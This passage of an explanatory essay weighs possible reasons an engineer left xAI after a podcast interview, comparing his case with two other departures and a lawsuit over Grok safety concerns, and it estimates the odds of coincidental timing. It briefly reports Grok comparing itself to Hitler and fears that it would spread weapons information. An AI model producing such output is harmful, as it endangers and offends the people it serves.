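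xAI was willing to go to court over secrets. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, over trade secrets. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) cites a written agreement in which the engineer had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Ghori's contract is not public, but it probably included a promise of confidentiality, as such contracts usually do at AI companies. xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had encouraged Li. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

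Li's case is only a loose parallel, since xAI accused Li of theft that benefited a rival, whereas Ghori talked in public under his own name. xAI doesn't appear to have sued Ghori. The interview also stayed online, although if xAI thought it contained serious secrets, it had good reason to ask Morse to cut them. Perhaps xAI did ask and Morse refused, or perhaps it decided that a missing episode would attract even more attention. Within two months, Musk himself announced that Macrohard was a joint project with Tesla, so he evidently didn't want to keep that connection secret for long. He may still have been angry that an engineer mentioned it first.

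xAI may have fired Ghori for speaking without approval. Many companies require employees to get permission before they talk to the media. If xAI had such a rule and Ghori broke it, the company could have fired him even if he said nothing notable. The approaching SpaceX merger makes this explanation more plausible.

Whether the interview caused Ghori's departure depends on whether anybody at xAI approved it, which no one has reported. Ghori tried to recruit people for his team, so he evidently did not think he was doing anything shameful. He may not have asked for permission. He said of his working life at xAI, "No one tells me 'no,'" and an engineer used to building an idea the same day could easily accept a podcaster's invitation just as freely. xAI may still have required approval for publicity, even if it encouraged engineers to ignore approvals in their own work.

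Ghori may have already planned to resign. He had founded several start-ups since 2019, including Khan Space Industries and Swiftink.io, and someone with that history might well leave a large company after ten months to start another. If he had already decided to leave, he had less to lose by being candid, so the planned departure could have caused the frank interview rather than the other way round.

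Ghori was recruiting for xAI in the interview, which suggests he wasn't already planning to leave. Some people do keep promoting a team they are about to leave, out of loyalty or to hide their plans, but it would have been an awkward thing to do to the recruits. He also didn't announce a new company. Money may have been another reason to stay. Start-ups often make new employees wait a year for their first shares, and Ghori would have lost his by resigning after ten months if he had that arrangement, but his terms are unknown.

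Ghori may have left for a reason unrelated to the interview, such as a falling-out with a manager over Macrohard, family reasons, or tiredness after months in the war room. Musk reorganised xAI about three weeks later, and Macrohard's new leader left soon afterwards, so the project may already have had problems that outsiders could not see. Such reasons rarely become public unless the person who left talks about them, so the lack of evidence for an ordinary explanation is only weak evidence against it.

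These explanations can overlap. A manager who was already unhappy with an engineer's work may decide to dismiss him because of an unapproved interview. A company can also tell an engineer to resign or be fired, and both sides can then truthfully say that he resigned.

### An engineer who mentioned Grok 3

Something similar happened to Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team. In early 2025 he posted on X his personal ranking of AI models for coding, including Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released. According to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign*, xAI asked him to delete the post because it considered the model's existence confidential, though Musk had already acknowledged it publicly. De Kraker wrote, "I resigned from xAI tonight," and Musk called the affair "weird".

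Windows Central says in the same article that De Kraker resigned, was forced to resign and lost his job. The coverage of Ghori is similarly confused, but De Kraker explained in a long post what xAI had objected to, so readers can see why all three descriptions might seem fair.

De Kraker's case makes it more believable that xAI would object to Ghori's interview. De Kraker had revealed almost nothing, and the information was already public, while Ghori revealed far more. The case also weakens a common defence of Ghori, that much of what he said matched what people already knew about xAI, because the same was true of De Kraker's post about Grok 3.

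But De Kraker could have deleted his post in seconds and kept working, if xAI's request was sincere, while Ghori had no power to take down an episode of someone else's podcast. De Kraker's ranking of coding models also had no obvious benefit for xAI, and he did not claim to be recruiting, whereas Ghori's interview advertised the company to the engineers it wanted to hire. Musk's reaction suggests that whoever enforced the rules against De Kraker had not asked Musk first. If the same people dealt with Ghori, Musk's opinion of the podcast may not have mattered.

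### An engineer who says xAI fired him over safety

Kim is the only one of the three who says outright that xAI dismissed him. The press reports are based on *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in the state court for Santa Clara County. It became public three days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading, when the companies had the most to lose from bad publicity. Kim had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. He is one party to a dispute and has professional reasons to want people to hear his account, though neither the timing nor his new job makes it false.

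He joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, which refines a model after pretraining, and later led development of research tools. According to the complaint, he feared that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers argue that his fears were justified in 2025, when Grok compared itself to Hitler.

The accused manager is Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor. According to Bellan, the complaint alleges that Ba told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. It also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid safety tests required by the European Union, and that Musk had to step in. Kim's lawyers say Musk had told xAI to follow the law and test its products properly, and that Ba ignored him.

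Kim planned to give his presentation in the week of 15 September 2025. He says that before he could, Ba called him into a meeting and told him they should "go [their] separate ...", without giving a satisfactory reason. He is seeking damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded when Reuters asked about the suit. Bellan had also asked Ba for comment. No court appears to have ruled on Kim's claims by early December 2026, so they remain allegations.

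Like the theories about Ghori, Kim's argument relies partly on timing. He was dismissed days before a presentation and infers that xAI wanted to prevent it. But he also describes months of complaints, a supervisor who rejected them and a conversation in which that supervisor ended his employment. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand emails and question witnesses under oath. The theories about Ghori have only the timing to support them, since there is no known warning, reported argument or lawsuit.

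Another difference is that Kim criticised xAI in private, while Ghori praised it in public. The legal explainer *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* notes that a win for Kim could strengthen California's protection for employees who raise safety concerns inside a company. That protection would not obviously help an engineer whose employer objected to an enthusiastic interview. Ghori might therefore have had little to gain from suing even if xAI did fire him over the podcast, so the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence that it didn't.

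If Kim's account is true, one co-founder could end a fairly senior engineer's job in a single meeting. The flat structure that let Ghori build an idea without asking anyone would then also have let a manager dismiss him just as quickly. But three men who left after talking about xAI are a badly skewed sample, because employees who talked about it and kept their jobs did not make the news. Several of those employees praised the company at the February meeting that Musk published.

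### How many others were leaving

One day after Ghori's post, co-founder Greg Yang stepped back from xAI, saying he had Lyme disease and wanted to focus on his health. Gizmodo and IBTimes UK both mentioned the timing and said that nothing connected the two exits.

Yang's departure shows how easily timing can mislead. If he had given a frank interview on 15 January and left on the 20th without explaining why, commentators would very likely have wrongly blamed the interview.

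Leaving xAI had become common among its founders. Fortune (2024) reported that, as of June, Kyle Kosic was the only founder to have left the company, which then had around 100 employees. Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025, Babuschkin to start a venture capital firm. Mint reported that senior executives also left that year, including Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X.

Yang was the fourth of the eleven co-founders besides Musk to leave. Tony Wu and Ba followed in February, and by 16 March Fortune put the total at nine. Three co-founders had left in nearly three years, and then six, including Yang, left within eight weeks. In February, Fortune had already called the scale of the exits unusual, even for an industry where researchers often move to rivals or start their own companies. Staff kept leaving after the merger, including the more than 50 Grok staff whom Wayt counted.

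Most of this happened after Ghori left, so it can't have influenced him directly. But some of its causes may already have been present in January, such as exhaustion, pressure to catch up with competitors or uncertainty about the merger. He could have been an early part of a wave of departures. But co-founders had far more money and job offers than an engineer who had been there ten months, so they would have found it easier to leave.

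### What a gap of four days can tell

The timing makes dismissal believable. The episode came out on a Thursday and Ghori announced his exit the following Monday, which is about how long it might take for clips to spread on X, a manager to see them and the company to act, especially as its staff worked weekends.

However, these are the dates of the episode's publication and Ghori's announcement, and the decisions behind them may have come earlier. Ghori recorded the interview before 15 January, but the exact date isn't public. If he asked for permission or told colleagues about it, xAI could have known well before the episode appeared. He might also have given notice at the start of the month and waited until his last day to post.

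The likelihood of a coincidence depends on how fast engineers were leaving xAI. If an engineer had a one in three chance of leaving in any given year, spread evenly across the year, the chance of leaving in a particular four-day period would be about one in 270. If engineers left as fast as the co-founders did in early 2026, when six of the remaining eight went in eight weeks, it would be about one in 19. The rate for staff engineers was probably somewhere between these two.

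Even a one-in-19 chance is fairly unlikely, so the timing favours some connection with the interview. But a planned resignation would also be a connection, so we need to compare how likely each explanation was to produce the same gap. Imagine 1,000 engineers in Ghori's position who gave the same interview, and assume that ten of them had already arranged to leave within four days of its publication. The table shows what share of the engineers who left in those four days would have been fired over the interview, depending on how strict xAI was.

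| Rate of unrelated departures | Unrelated exits within four days | Share fired if xAI dismisses 5 of the 1,000 | Share fired if xAI dismisses 50 of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three a year | 4 | 26% | 78% |
| As fast as the co-founders in early 2026 | 54 | 7% | 44% |

The share of these engineers whom xAI fired ranges from 7 to 78 per cent, even though all of them left within four days. It falls with higher turnover, because more of the exits happen by chance in that window, and rises if the company is stricter. De Kraker's experience is a reason to think that xAI was strict, at least about unreleased models, but one case is not enough to choose a column.

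There is also a selection effect, because people remember this interview for Ghori's departure straight afterwards. If 50 engineers across the AI industry gave similarly frank interviews each year, and each had the lower one in 270 chance of leaving within four days for some other reason, one would do so about every five or six years. That departure would look as suspicious as Ghori's, and nobody would write about the interviews that no departure followed.

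The dates can't settle whether the interview caused Ghori's departure, but some fairly ordinary records could. A resignation letter from before 15 January would rule out dismissal over the published episode, and a message approving the interview would make the theory that he lacked permission very hard to believe. A written complaint about the podcast from xAI to Ghori between the Thursday and the Monday would be much better evidence of a link than anything the press has reported.
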